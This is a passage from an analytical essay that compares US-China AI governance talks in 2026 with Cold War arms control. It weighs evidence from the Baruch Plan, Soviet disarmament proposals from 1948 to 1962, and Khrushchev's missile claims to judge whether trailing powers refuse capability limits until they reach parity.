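Beijing's conduct in September fits the terms view fairly well. On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework. According to The Straits Times, the framework described a tendency in AI towards "recursive self-improvement", the danger on which Amodei had based his appeal. China thus acknowledged the danger but rejected the terms. In its editorial, China Daily complained that Americans were writing the rules without China.

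One objection is that narrow agreements may never lead to capability limits. States may sign them only because they give up little by doing so, in which case even many such agreements would not be evidence that a state would accept a cap. McGuire makes this point about the 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. He says nuclear weapons are likely a "class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

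He may have been too pessimistic about that. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But this is still a rule of conduct, and small agreements can stall too. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that it was not yet working in mid-November.

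Supporters of the terms view can answer that better testing and faster warnings are worth having even if they lead to nothing further. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* presents exchanges about risk as first steps towards similar safety rules in both countries. R Street also thinks talks can lead to limits, which is why it wants Washington to be careful.

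The Cold War record doesn't settle whether trailing powers refuse arms limits until they reach parity. The two superpowers signed SALT I nine years after the hotline agreement and the test ban. Over those years they gained experience negotiating, but the Soviet Union also caught up with the United States in ICBMs, so supporters of the acceptable-terms view and of the parity-first view can both cite SALT I as evidence.

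### What each view predicts

A trailing power's decision to sign rules of conduct is weak evidence for choosing among the four views, because all of them allow it to sign some. Its response to capability limits is better evidence, provided that the offer is serious and the analyst states in advance what would make it fair. Otherwise a supporter of the terms view can explain any refusal by finding a fault in the terms. In the table, the trailing power knows it is behind, and the parity-first view appears in its weak form.

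| View | Rule of conduct, such as a duty to report accidents | Capability limit, such as a cap on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parity-first | May accept, since the rule leaves it free to catch up | Refuses until it reaches parity in the stated measure, even if the cap is equal |
| Pressure | Accepts if the rule costs it little; otherwise stalls or fails to comply | Refuses while it believes it can catch up; negotiates once it fears the leader is pulling away |
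| Slow-the-leader | Seeks the rule, especially if it would delay the leader | Seeks the cap readily, but resists checks on its own compliance |
| Terms | Accepts if both sides recognize the danger and the rule binds both | Accepts an equal, checkable cap aimed at a shared danger; refuses one that locks in the gap |

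## Why Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946

The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan is the earliest case that supporters of the parity-first view can cite, and it seems to fit that view well. Moscow knew it was behind. In October 1946 Stalin told an American news agency that Russia had no atomic bomb, as UPI (1946) reported. But supporters of the terms view can reply that he would have refused the same plan even if he had had a hundred bombs. Which view better explains the refusal depends on what the plan would have required of each country, and in what order.

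### What the United States proposed

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy, but insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, explains that this mattered because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly were closer to Washington than to Moscow.

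A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, drafted an American position with the help of a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They wanted an international body to hold a worldwide monopoly on dangerous atomic work, instead of sending inspectors to check national programmes. They left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, kept most of their plan and added punishments for violations.

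Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out roughly this sequence:

1. Governments agree on a charter for an International Atomic Development Authority, which fixes its powers and the stages by which it takes over.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control. Its staff can enter and leave every member country.
3. The Authority owns or manages all plants that can make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and it alone may do research on atomic explosives. Nations may run safer facilities, such as research reactors, under licence.
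4. Governments fix punishments for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country can veto them.
5. Once this system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has and gives the Authority its remaining know-how.

International ownership would have made inspection easier, because any dangerous plant the Authority did not own would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. Baruch opposed the veto because he thought a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

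Baruch set no date for the United States to give up its bombs. In March, in his letter introducing the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946), Acheson had pointed out that its plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the new agency began work. Baruch defended the delay by arguing that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have made the same complaint, since it would have had to open its territory and hand over its uranium, relying on an American promise to disarm later.

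### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed Baruch's order of controls first and disarmament second. Under his draft convention, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would outlaw the making and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violators. His *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (Gromyko, 1946) dealt with control, but he wanted the commission to consider how to enforce the ban only after it had taken effect.

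In July he defended this plan before the commission's control committee. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of 26 July, says he called his convention practical and dismissed other countries' proposals as radical only on the surface. Five days later, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he denied that Moscow wanted to leave punishment solely to national governments, and said the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary. Moscow could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. He thought Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He also objected to how the Americans negotiated. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946) reports his complaint that no country has the right to tell the others to accept its plan or go without a convention.

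Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit the Authority while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's convention would have banned both countries' weapons programmes, but the United States would have had to destroy its few bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Washington was as unwilling to accept Gromyko's sequence as Moscow was to accept Baruch's. According to the Department of Energy's historians, Washington would not give up the bomb without adequate controls because American troops were going home quickly and it saw Soviet forces as a threat to Europe. The United States was the trailing power in ground forces in Europe, and it refused to give up the weapon that made up for that weakness.

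### The cables between Molotov and Stalin

Stalin spent the autumn of 1946 at Sochi while his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attended the General Assembly in New York. They exchanged coded cables in which Stalin used the name Druzhkov. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained copies from Stalin's papers in a Russian state archive. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

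On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist who advised the Soviet delegation on the commission, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He argued that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The letter is evidence that one well-placed adviser thought the public position needed repair, but it doesn't show that he expected or wanted an agreement.

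Molotov did not act on this at first. In *Cable Nos. 97-98* (Molotov, 1946), sent on 27 October, he proposed four points on general disarmament, which made a ban on atomic weapons the first priority but did not mention control. A day later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Holloway doubts that the timing was a coincidence. Molotov presented his four points to the General Assembly on 29 October and condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly.

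On 7 November, in *Cable No. 198* (Molotov, 1946), Molotov asked Stalin to approve a fifth point for the Soviet plan, calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies to check both arms reductions and the atomic ban. He said the American press was "bombarding" the plan for its silence on control. This is good evidence that public criticism led him to propose the point when he did. He left the details for later, so the cable does not show whether he would have let inspectors enter Soviet plants.

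Stalin agreed two days later, with one change. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (Stalin, 1946), he wanted permanent control of the atomic ban but only temporary control of other arms reductions, because continued control after the reductions would be "not to our advantage". This suited a country that was behind in atomic bombs but ahead in troops. Inspectors would have kept watching American atomic plants, as well as Soviet ones, long after they had stopped counting Soviet divisions. Stalin even preferred to adopt an American proposal on control, so that the whole package could pass as a joint one.

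Molotov then worried that critics would notice the temporary part. In *Cable Nos. 423-424* (Molotov, 1946), he suggested leaving out the words that revealed it, and Stalin approved. The two men were plainly managing appearances, but governments also do that with proposals they mean.

Molotov was more flexible about the veto in private than Gromyko had been in public. In *Cable Nos. 512-515* (Molotov, 1946), sent in December, he commented on a US draft resolution on arms reductions. He thought Moscow needed a veto while governments were drafting a convention, so that it could refuse to sign a bad one. Once they had signed, he thought, no country would use a veto and all would have to observe the terms. But he was discussing arms reductions in general, he did not address who would punish a violator, and he doubted that a convention would ever become "a fact at all".

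Stalin accepted the American draft as a starting point in *Incoming Cable No. 2209* (Stalin, 1946). He also told Molotov to drop an amendment on when governments should report their forces, because it was too transparent and would give the other side an easy victory. But on 8 December the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported that Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, seemed to have instructions to concede nothing, and that he insisted on Security Council rules for the control commissions. Even so, on 14 December the Assembly's First Committee unanimously adopted a disarmament resolution containing most of Molotov's wording.

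The atomic commission voted on 30 December. Its report to the Security Council incorporated Baruch's proposals, and under a clause in the report, published by the United Nations (1946), no government could use a veto to obstruct control or inspection. Gromyko made three objections, which the Australian Delegation cabled home that evening:

- The report did not place the control system within the Security Council.
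- Its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter.
- A decision to prohibit atomic weapons should come first.

He asked the commission to discuss Baruch's latest proposals item by item instead. The commission refused and adopted the report, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could abstain without giving up its opposition, because it could still block the plan in the Security Council.

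Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position, but that this does not mean they thought agreement was possible or desirable. He thinks it made sense for them to criticize the American plan and offer a coherent alternative, so that Washington would gain no political advantage from its monopoly. The cables fit this view well, though they are mostly about wording and tactics. If the two men had already decided against any agreement, they would not have needed to keep telling each other so.

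### The Soviet positions of 1947 and 1948

In June 1947 the Soviet Union presented its own plan for international inspection and control of atomic resources. The plan required governments to outlaw atomic weapons first, according to the caption of a press photograph, *Russian Atomic Control Plan*. Moscow had now accepted inspection in principle, which makes it harder to argue that it refused the Baruch Plan simply because it rejected all inspection. But the offer committed Moscow to little as long as Washington rejected the condition.

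By November 1948 delegates were discussing quotas, which would have capped each country's mining of atomic minerals and production of atomic energy. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), another record from Stalin's papers, has "approved" written on it. It privately allowed Soviet delegates to discuss quotas but not to accept them. It argued that quotas made no sense before a ban, since they would not stop the Americans from using atomic energy for war. It also warned that quotas would give the Americans and British an excuse to demand a control body, which would "certainly be turned into a tool" against the Soviet Union.

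Someone qualified that last argument by hand. In the corrected text, the control body would become such a tool without a ban, while the Americans and British had many atomic bombs. The correction tied the danger to the American lead, whereas the typed version had condemned a control body at this stage without giving the bomb as a reason.

The directive is better evidence than Gromyko's speeches because its drafters were writing for their own side. Quotas were also a capability limit, so parity-first analysts can count this as a refusal by a trailing power. But the quotas would have left existing American bombs in place, and a supporter of the terms view would expect Moscow to refuse for that reason. The directive also dates from 1948, after the blockade of Berlin had begun, so we can't infer from it what Stalin thought in June 1946.

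### Three explanations

One explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb and would have refused any plan that prevented it. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". In November 1946, the American embassy in Moscow also found no sign that the Soviets would abandon their "gigantic atomic research project".

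The bomb programme is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stalin started it before he had any American offer to consider, and a careful government might keep building while it negotiated, as the United States did. Gromyko, who delivered the refusal, gives more direct testimony. But he was giving his opinion of Stalin's intentions, not reporting a conversation, and he immediately added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. His testimony therefore doesn't settle whether Stalin would have stopped if he had believed the Americans would disarm.

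If this explanation is right, it supports the parity-first view's claim that trailing powers refuse limits before parity, but not its claim that they accept them afterward, because a leader determined to get a bomb may keep refusing limits once he has one.

Another explanation is that Moscow wanted to protect its secrecy and its veto. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted to follow its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The remark was private, which makes it more credible than a speech, but the source is Lindsay's report, and Sobolev may not have known what Stalin thought. Lindsay concluded that even an American halt in bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspection. One conversation is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Washington never tested it by offering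 a halt.

Moscow's fear of being outvoted was reasonable, because a body without a veto would probably have had a majority friendly to the United States, as the commission did when it voted ten to none. Six governments had endorsed Baruch's proposals by the time Gromyko first replied, according to a telegram from the American embassy, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946). This explanation favours the terms view, because more bombs would not have given Moscow more votes. The cables weaken it a little, because they show Stalin willing to endorse permanent atomic inspection and Molotov willing to do without a veto once a convention was in force.

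The third explanation is that Moscow distrusted the plan's stages. It held to this objection more consistently than to any other, from Gromyko's first reply through the directive of 1948. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) treats the stages as one of the three main issues in the negotiations, along with inspection and enforcement. She faults American negotiators for paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. But she also writes that the Soviet Union was trying to reduce the bomb's influence in diplomacy while working hard to get its own. Demanding a ban on the bomb first would have served that purpose whether or not Moscow distrusted the stages.

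Moscow's distrust of the stages fits both the view that trailing powers refuse limits until they reach parity and the view that they refuse because of the terms. The stages were a term of the plan, but they endangered Moscow only because it had no bombs. If both countries had been armed, the same stages would have let both keep their weapons until the end. Moscow may therefore have rejected the terms because it was behind.

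Stalin's determination to have a bomb seems the most likely of the three explanations, given the crash programme and Gromyko's testimony. The plan's terms then made refusal easy to defend. But this conclusion rests as much on a judgement about Stalin's character and priorities as on the documents.

### Would equal strength have changed the answer?

Nuclear parity would have removed Moscow's objection to the plan's stages but not its other two objections. A Soviet Union with as many bombs as the United States would still have had to let an international body run its uranium mines and atomic plants, and submit to punishments it could not veto. It would also have had to give up an arsenal it already had, which is probably harder than giving up one it was still trying to build.

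SALT I gives some idea of what Moscow would accept when it was much stronger, and it required no foreign inspectors or international ownership of nuclear facilities. The comparison is imperfect because satellites had by then reduced the need for inspectors. Without them, Moscow might have had to choose between inspection and no treaty. But the Baruch Plan would have required far more than Moscow conceded in SALT I. Moscow probably could not have accepted the plan at any level of strength, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether trailing powers wait for parity.

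An American offer to stop making bombs on the day inspectors began work in both countries would have been a better test, but Washington never made that offer. The Department of Energy's historians find that American officials disagreed about the veto but did not consider concessions on the Authority or the stages.

### What would settle the dispute

This account lacks a record of Stalin's own reasoning. The most useful one would date from the five days between Baruch's speech and Gromyko's reply. The published cables begin four months later, when the refusal was already public. Beria's files are a sensible place to look, since Skobeltsyn addressed his complaint to Beria as well as to the foreign minister.

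If Stalin told Beria that work on the bomb must go on even if the Americans destroyed theirs first, no terms would have satisfied him. If he discussed what the Soviet Union would have to close down in return for American disarmament, the terms mattered to him. An order to hide plants from future inspectors would suggest that he was ready to sign a ban and break it.

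## What Soviet disarmament proposals were for, 1948 to 1962

Moscow kept proposing disarmament after rejecting the Baruch Plan, often in more sweeping terms than the West did. Historians disagree about whether these proposals were propaganda, attempts to cancel the American advantage, or real offers. A proposal could be more than one of these. For example, a plan to abolish the bomb would have cancelled the American advantage, and Moscow might also have been willing to sign it.

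The United States led in nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union led in troops, so a simple way to compare the proposals is by which lead each would have removed, and when.

| Proposal | American lead in nuclear weapons | Soviet lead in troops |
|---|---|---|
| September 1948: atomic ban and a one-third cut in forces | Removed | Kept in proportion |
| March 1950: Stockholm Appeal | Removed | Untouched |
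| May 1955: staged disarmament | Removed, after most of the troop cuts | Removed by equal ceilings |
| March 1956: cuts in conventional forces | Mostly untouched | Removed by equal ceilings |
| September 1959: general and complete disarmament | Removed in the last stage | Removed in earlier stages |
| June 1960: revised plan for the same | Removed in the first stage | Removed by the end |
| September 1961: McCloy-Zorin principles | No figures; neither side may gain an advantage at any stage | The same |

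### Banning the bomb, 1948 to 1950

On 25 September 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council ban atomic weapons and cut their armaments and armed forces by a third. By Gorton's figures for that year, Soviet forces would have fallen from 2.9 million men to about 1.9 million, and American forces from 1.7 million to about 1.1 million. The Soviet Union would still have had 1.7 times as many troops, and the United States would have lost the weapon that offset that difference.

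Seven years later, the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, told the party's Central Committee that nobody could have been expected to accept such a plan. In *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Concluding Word* (1955), he imagined a Soviet army of six million men and a Western one of three million. A one-third cut would leave the Soviets with four million and the West with two million. He said the West would "send us to the devil" and would have convincing arguments for doing so.

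He was speaking in private, which makes this good evidence that Soviet leaders came to see the one-third cut as hopeless. But he was attacking Molotov, the foreign minister, and had a reason to make the old policy sound foolish. His speech also does not show that Stalin had proposed the cut in order to have it refused.

Moscow had used a different formula when it felt weak. In *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, an official collection published in Moscow, Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986) describe a 1928 Soviet draft that would have cut arsenals by a half, a third or a quarter, with the largest arsenals losing the most. They insist that Soviet disarmament policy was never propaganda. Still, the change from a sliding scale in 1928 to a flat one-third cut in 1948 fits the Soviet Union's interests, since it had feared larger armies in 1928 but had a larger army itself by 1948.

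In March 1950 a Soviet-backed peace movement led by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie took the campaign to the public with the Stockholm Appeal. The appeal called for an unconditional ban on atomic weapons under strict international control, and for the first government to use them to be treated as a war criminal. The organizers claimed about 500 million signatures, including nearly every adult in the Soviet Union. That number is a poor measure of opinion, since people in communist countries could not easily refuse to sign.

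The Stockholm Appeal of 1950 called for a ban on atomic weapons but no cut in troops. A ban would have weakened the United States far more than the Soviet Union, which had only a few bombs that year. The appeal is the clearest case of propaganda among these proposals, because it asked citizens for signatures and gave governments no treaty terms to negotiate.

### The proposal of 10 May 1955

After Stalin's death Moscow moved towards Western positions, though unevenly. In September 1954 it agreed to negotiate on the basis of an Anglo-French plan to reduce conventional and nuclear arms in stages. In February 1955 it again demanded the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, and in March it returned to the Anglo-French plan. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), an MIT study for the US disarmament agency, treats the Soviet proposal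 of 10 May as a turning point.

Its main terms were these:

- The Soviet Union, the United States and China would each reduce their forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men, and Britain and France to 650,000 each.
- The nuclear ban would take effect after three quarters of the conventional reductions.
- Countries would make the reductions in two stages of a year each, and close all their foreign bases in 1956 and 1957.
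- Nuclear tests would stop in the first stage.
- International inspectors would watch for preparations for a surprise attack from fixed posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.
- A single control body would gain powers as disarmament went on, but the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would deal with violations.

The force ceilings and the three-quarters rule were Western ideas. According to Hansard (1955), the record of the British parliament, the minister Anthony Nutting told members on 13 June that Moscow had adopted several key Western proposals. He called this an important step forward, but said it was unclear whether the control body would have enough power. Asked whether the offer depended on keeping West Germany out of Western defence, he said it did not.

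By Khrushchev's round numbers, a ceiling of 1.5 million men would have required the Soviet Union to cut 4.5 million and the United States 1.5 million. Three quarters of the way through the cuts, the Soviet Union would have had about 2.6 million men and the United States about 1.9 million. Moscow's lead would have fallen from 3 million men to about 750,000 before the nuclear ban took effect. At a steady pace, those cuts would have taken about eighteen months, whereas Gromyko's 1946 plan had allowed only three months.

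The alliances' forces would also have been roughly equal in size. At the top of the permitted range, the Soviet Union and China would together have had 3 million men, and the three Western powers 2.8 million.

Other terms favoured Moscow. American bombers depended heavily on foreign bases, so closing them would have weakened the American nuclear force well before the ban. The inspection terms would have given the control body unlimited access to "objects of control" but did not specify what these were. Moscow also admitted in the text that governments could hide the manufacture of atomic weapons from any inspectors.

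This admission gave Washington a fair reason to hesitate, since Moscow was asking for a ban that by its own account nobody could fully check. But the Soviet Union also faced a risk from cheating. In 1955 the United States had about 3,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 200, so if each had secretly kept one in twenty, the Americans would have had about 150 and the Soviets 10.

The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said on 12 May that he was "gratified" to see Moscow accept so many Western ideas. Six days later, over Soviet objections, the Western delegations suspended the talks until after the July summit in Geneva. At the summit, Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin complained that the Western governments had still not given their views on the May proposal, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*. President Eisenhower proposed instead that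 each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, a plan known as Open Skies.

On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit, including the troop ceilings Moscow had just accepted. Stassen had first suggested giving the old positions "inactive status". The official who replied wrote, in a letter the State Department published, that he wasn't sure he knew what all of them were. Henry Cabot Lodge, the US representative at the United Nations, later told Stassen that he should have the authority to lift the reservation, particularly on conventional reductions (*Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*).

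### Was 1955 a missed chance?

Evangelista (1990) argues in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, and that the talks failed because the United States did not want a treaty. He bases this on declassified American documents, including a memorandum from the defence secretary that the government released in full only in 1989, at Evangelista's request.

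He puts the argument in terms of game theory. Analysts often treat arms talks as a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each side most wants to arm while the other disarms, but would rather that both limit their arms than that both keep building. If so, an agreement would benefit both, and the difficulty is trust. A side can try to build trust by making a concession and then copying whatever the other does, a strategy called Tit-for-Tat. Evangelista thinks the game in 1955 was Deadlock, because the United States preferred an arms race to mutual limits. The two games differ only in the order of the middle choices:

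| Rank | Prisoners' Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Only the other side limits its arms | Only the other side limits its arms |
| Second | Both limit | Neither limits |
| Third | Neither limits | Both limit |
| Worst | Only one's own side limits its arms | Only one's own side limits its arms |

In a game of Deadlock, Soviet concessions could not have produced a treaty, because the United States did not want one. Evangelista points to pressures for arming inside each country, which Tit-for-Tat leaves out because it treats a government as a single actor.

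Later American conduct supports him. In *Letter From the President's Special Assistant (Stassen) to the Secretary of State*, Stassen wrote that a discussion with the Soviet delegation had succeeded in "keeping the negotiations going without any new commitments of the U.S. Government". He was also pleased that the United States could "at last get rid of" its 1952 paper on force levels, the source of the ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men.

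The American documents can't show that Moscow would have signed. A rival view is that Soviet leaders made the offer because they counted on the West to refuse it. Khrushchev told the Central Committee in July that the new approach would knock the trumps out of the imperialists' hands and let Moscow take the initiative. The full text also appeared in New York as a twelve-page pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), which suggests an interest in publicity, though governments publicize sincere offers too.

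Other evidence suggests that Moscow was at least prepared for the West to accept its offer. In the same speech, Khrushchev said that the party leadership had given Molotov a warning because he had sent the Soviet delegate instructions that differed from its decision on arms control. The leadership would probably not have cared so much about the details of a purely public gesture, although a leader might have pursued the matter to embarrass a rival. At Geneva, Bulganin dropped the two-year timetable and the closure of foreign bases, which were among the terms the West found hardest to accept. He would probably have kept them if he had wanted a refusal. But he also added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller countries, which would have blocked the planned West German army of 500,000.

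Moscow had also just agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria. Khrushchev said he had asked Molotov what the troops were for if the Soviet Union did not intend to start a war. Khrushchev was willing to give up a real military position for a political gain, so we can't assume he would have refused to give up others.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that nobody ever fully assessed Soviet policy, because the West did not explore the offer. I think they are right. Evangelista makes a strong case that Washington would have refused a treaty, but we still don't know whether Moscow would have signed one. In 1955 the West missed a chance to find out, and it may also have missed a chance for disarmament.

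### Conventional cuts without a nuclear ban

On 27 March 1956 Moscow offered to reduce conventional forces to the May 1955 levels within two years without waiting for nuclear disarmament. Controls would cover military units, bases, arms depots and conventional weapons factories, and the control body would start work a month before the first reductions. The plan's narrower nuclear provisions would end thermonuclear weapons tests by both countries and remove atomic weapons from German territory.

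This proposal is the hardest to explain as an attempt to cancel the American advantage, because the Soviet Union would have given up its lead in troops while the United States kept nearly all of its bombs. But Moscow may have cared more about keeping American nuclear weapons out of Germany than about keeping a large army, and the plan would also have limited West German rearmament.

The Western powers had raised their proposed ceiling for Soviet and American forces to 2.5 million men. In July Gromyko appeared to accept this as a first step, provided that the lower ceilings followed, but he made it part of a larger programme that again included a complete nuclear ban. In a speech published by the United Nations (1956), a Western delegate accused Moscow of retreating because it had dropped its own condition that large-scale disarmament depend on political settlements.

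### General and complete disarmament, 1959 to 1962

On 18 September 1959 Khrushchev asked the United Nations to abolish all armed forces within four years. Under his plan, the Soviet Union, the United States and China would first reduce their forces to 1.7 million men each. In the second stage, all countries would disband their remaining forces and close their foreign bases. In the last stage, they would destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles, leaving only lightly armed police. The plan would have removed the Soviet lead in troops before the American lead in nuclear weapons.

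In his address to the General Assembly, Khrushchev also promised to spend some of the savings from disarmament on aid to poorer countries and called for Beijing to take China's seat. He was clearly speaking to other governments as well as the American one.

In December 1959, Khrushchev told his colleagues in *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev* (Khrushchev, 1959) that governments which did not want to disarm could not reject the plan openly, so they would stall. He expected a ten-nation committee to lose it in a "labyrinth" of discussion, and he wanted to act first so that Moscow would keep the initiative. The note is good evidence that he valued the plan for its political effect and did not expect a treaty soon. It is weaker evidence about whether he would have carried out the plan if the West had agreed.

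In June 1960, after the Paris summit collapsed, Moscow sent all 82 members of the United Nations a revised disarmament plan. The final goal was the same, but the plan moved the abolition of bombers, missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons to the first stage. This order was much better for Moscow. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the first stage would have removed about 1,560 American strategic launchers and 138 Soviet ones.

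In 1961 John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, negotiated a joint statement of principles for future talks. The statement set general and complete disarmament as the goal, to be carried out in stages with time limits and under strict international control. The reductions had to be balanced so that no state gained a military advantage at any point. The General Assembly endorsed the principles unanimously that December.

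An agreement on principles did not require either side to give up any weapons. McCloy wanted inspectors to count the weapons a country kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin refused, arguing that this would be control over armaments, not over disarmament.

Under Zorin's rule, inspectors who watched Moscow scrap ten ICBMs would not have known whether 20 or 200 were left. Norris and Cochran list only 30 Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1962, so a full count would have revealed how few there were. Zorin's refusal fits the argument that a trailing power resists inspection to hide its weakness. It also fits the Soviet dislike of foreign inspectors, which was older than the missiles.

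### The troop cuts Moscow made anyway

The Soviet Union reduced its forces without any treaty. Khrushchev said in January 1960 that they had fallen from about 5.8 million men in 1955 to 3.6 million, and Evangelista notes that Western analysts generally accept his figures. *This Day In History* describes one of the smaller cuts, of 300,000 men in January 1958, nearly 60,000 of them from Hungary and East Germany.

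In a December 1959 note, Khrushchev proposed cutting another 1 to 1.5 million Soviet troops within two years, whatever other countries did. He argued that Soviet missiles made a huge army unnecessary, and that Western governments that kept large armies would drain their own economies. He also thought that people abroad who sincerely wanted disarmament would doubt his four-year disarmament plan as long as the Soviet army stayed the same size. In January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million. Time's *Russia with epaulets off* linked the cut to a shortage of workers for his seven-year economic plan.

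That would have left about 2.4 million men, just under the ceiling the West had proposed in 1956. The cuts are strong evidence that Moscow could have accepted that number. They also weaken the claim that Soviet troop proposals were empty, because Khrushchev was prepared to make large reductions without getting anything in return.

Khrushchev's troop cuts don't show that he was ready for a treaty. A government can make cuts on its own without admitting inspectors, and it can reverse them later. In July 1961 he suspended the reductions and blamed the Western build-up over Berlin, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough talk from Khrushchev*. The cuts also don't show whether he would have given up nuclear weapons, which he was relying on to replace the troops.

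His argument from missile strength is an example of why Soviet statements need careful reading. Evangelista notes that Soviet supporters of negotiation often had to tell domestic critics that the country was strong enough to accept arms control, even when the United States was far ahead. Some Western analysts took these claims at face value. Soviet officials who said that strength made an agreement possible may have been trying to persuade critics in Moscow, so such remarks are weak evidence for the parity-first view.

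### Total bans and partial limits

A trailing power may propose a total ban and refuse a partial limit because the limit would preserve the gap that a ban would remove. Moscow did this in 1948, when it proposed a ban on atomic weapons in September and privately ruled out production quotas two months later. It could reach equality by building its own bombs or by getting rid of everyone's, but quotas would have made it harder to build bombs and would not have eliminated existing ones.

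The 1955 text fits this pattern less well. It aimed for a total ban, but it would have let the United States keep its bombs while both sides cut most of their excess troops. The Soviet plan of that March also called for nuclear production to stop at the start of the second stage. If the May timetable had kept that step, production would have stopped about six months before the ban took effect, with the United States far ahead. Moscow was apparently willing to accept a temporary freeze that left it behind, as long as the same agreement provided for ending its inferiority.

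So the lesson holds only for limits that are meant to last and that cover a capability in which the state trails. The March 1956 plan was a partial measure, but it mostly limited troops, where Moscow was ahead. The nuclear test ban that Moscow first proposed in 1955 is harder to square with the lesson, because it would have stopped tests while the United States had the larger and better arsenal.

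The Soviet record also contradicts the simple belief that weakness makes a government avoid arms limits. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, though they decline to adopt the idea as their own view. Soviet interest in serious measures, on this hypothesis, might be highest when Moscow saw no military breakthrough ahead and accepted Western superiority as permanent. This hypothesis is close to the pressure view.

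A very low limit could serve a trailing power almost as well as a ban. In September 1962 Gromyko told the United Nations that the two superpowers might keep a small, agreed number of missiles until the end of the second stage of disarmament. By the end of that year the United States had nearly seven times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, so a low enough equal limit would have removed most of the American lead while leaving both countries armed.

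## Whether bluffing about missiles could replace parity, 1957 to 1961

In December 1959, when Khrushchev told his colleagues that missiles had made a huge army unnecessary, the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. In public he claimed to have far more of them, and many Americans believed their country was falling behind.

Parity depends partly on belief, since both sides have to judge that they are roughly equal. If it is enough for the leading power to believe this, a trailing power can bluff and negotiate as an equal years before it catches up. But if the equality has to be real, a bluff may help the trailing power start negotiations but leave it unable to sign any agreement that lets the other side count its weapons.

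### From the first ICBM to the Gilpatric speech

On 26 August 1957 Moscow announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The missile test was real, but Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode, explains that the missile was unwieldy and needed so much supporting equipment that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location.

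Americans were alarmed almost at once. In November a committee advising President Eisenhower, chaired by Horace Rowan Gaither, warned that Moscow could have a "significant" ICBM force by the end of 1959. The report was top secret, but officials leaked some of its conclusions to the press, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

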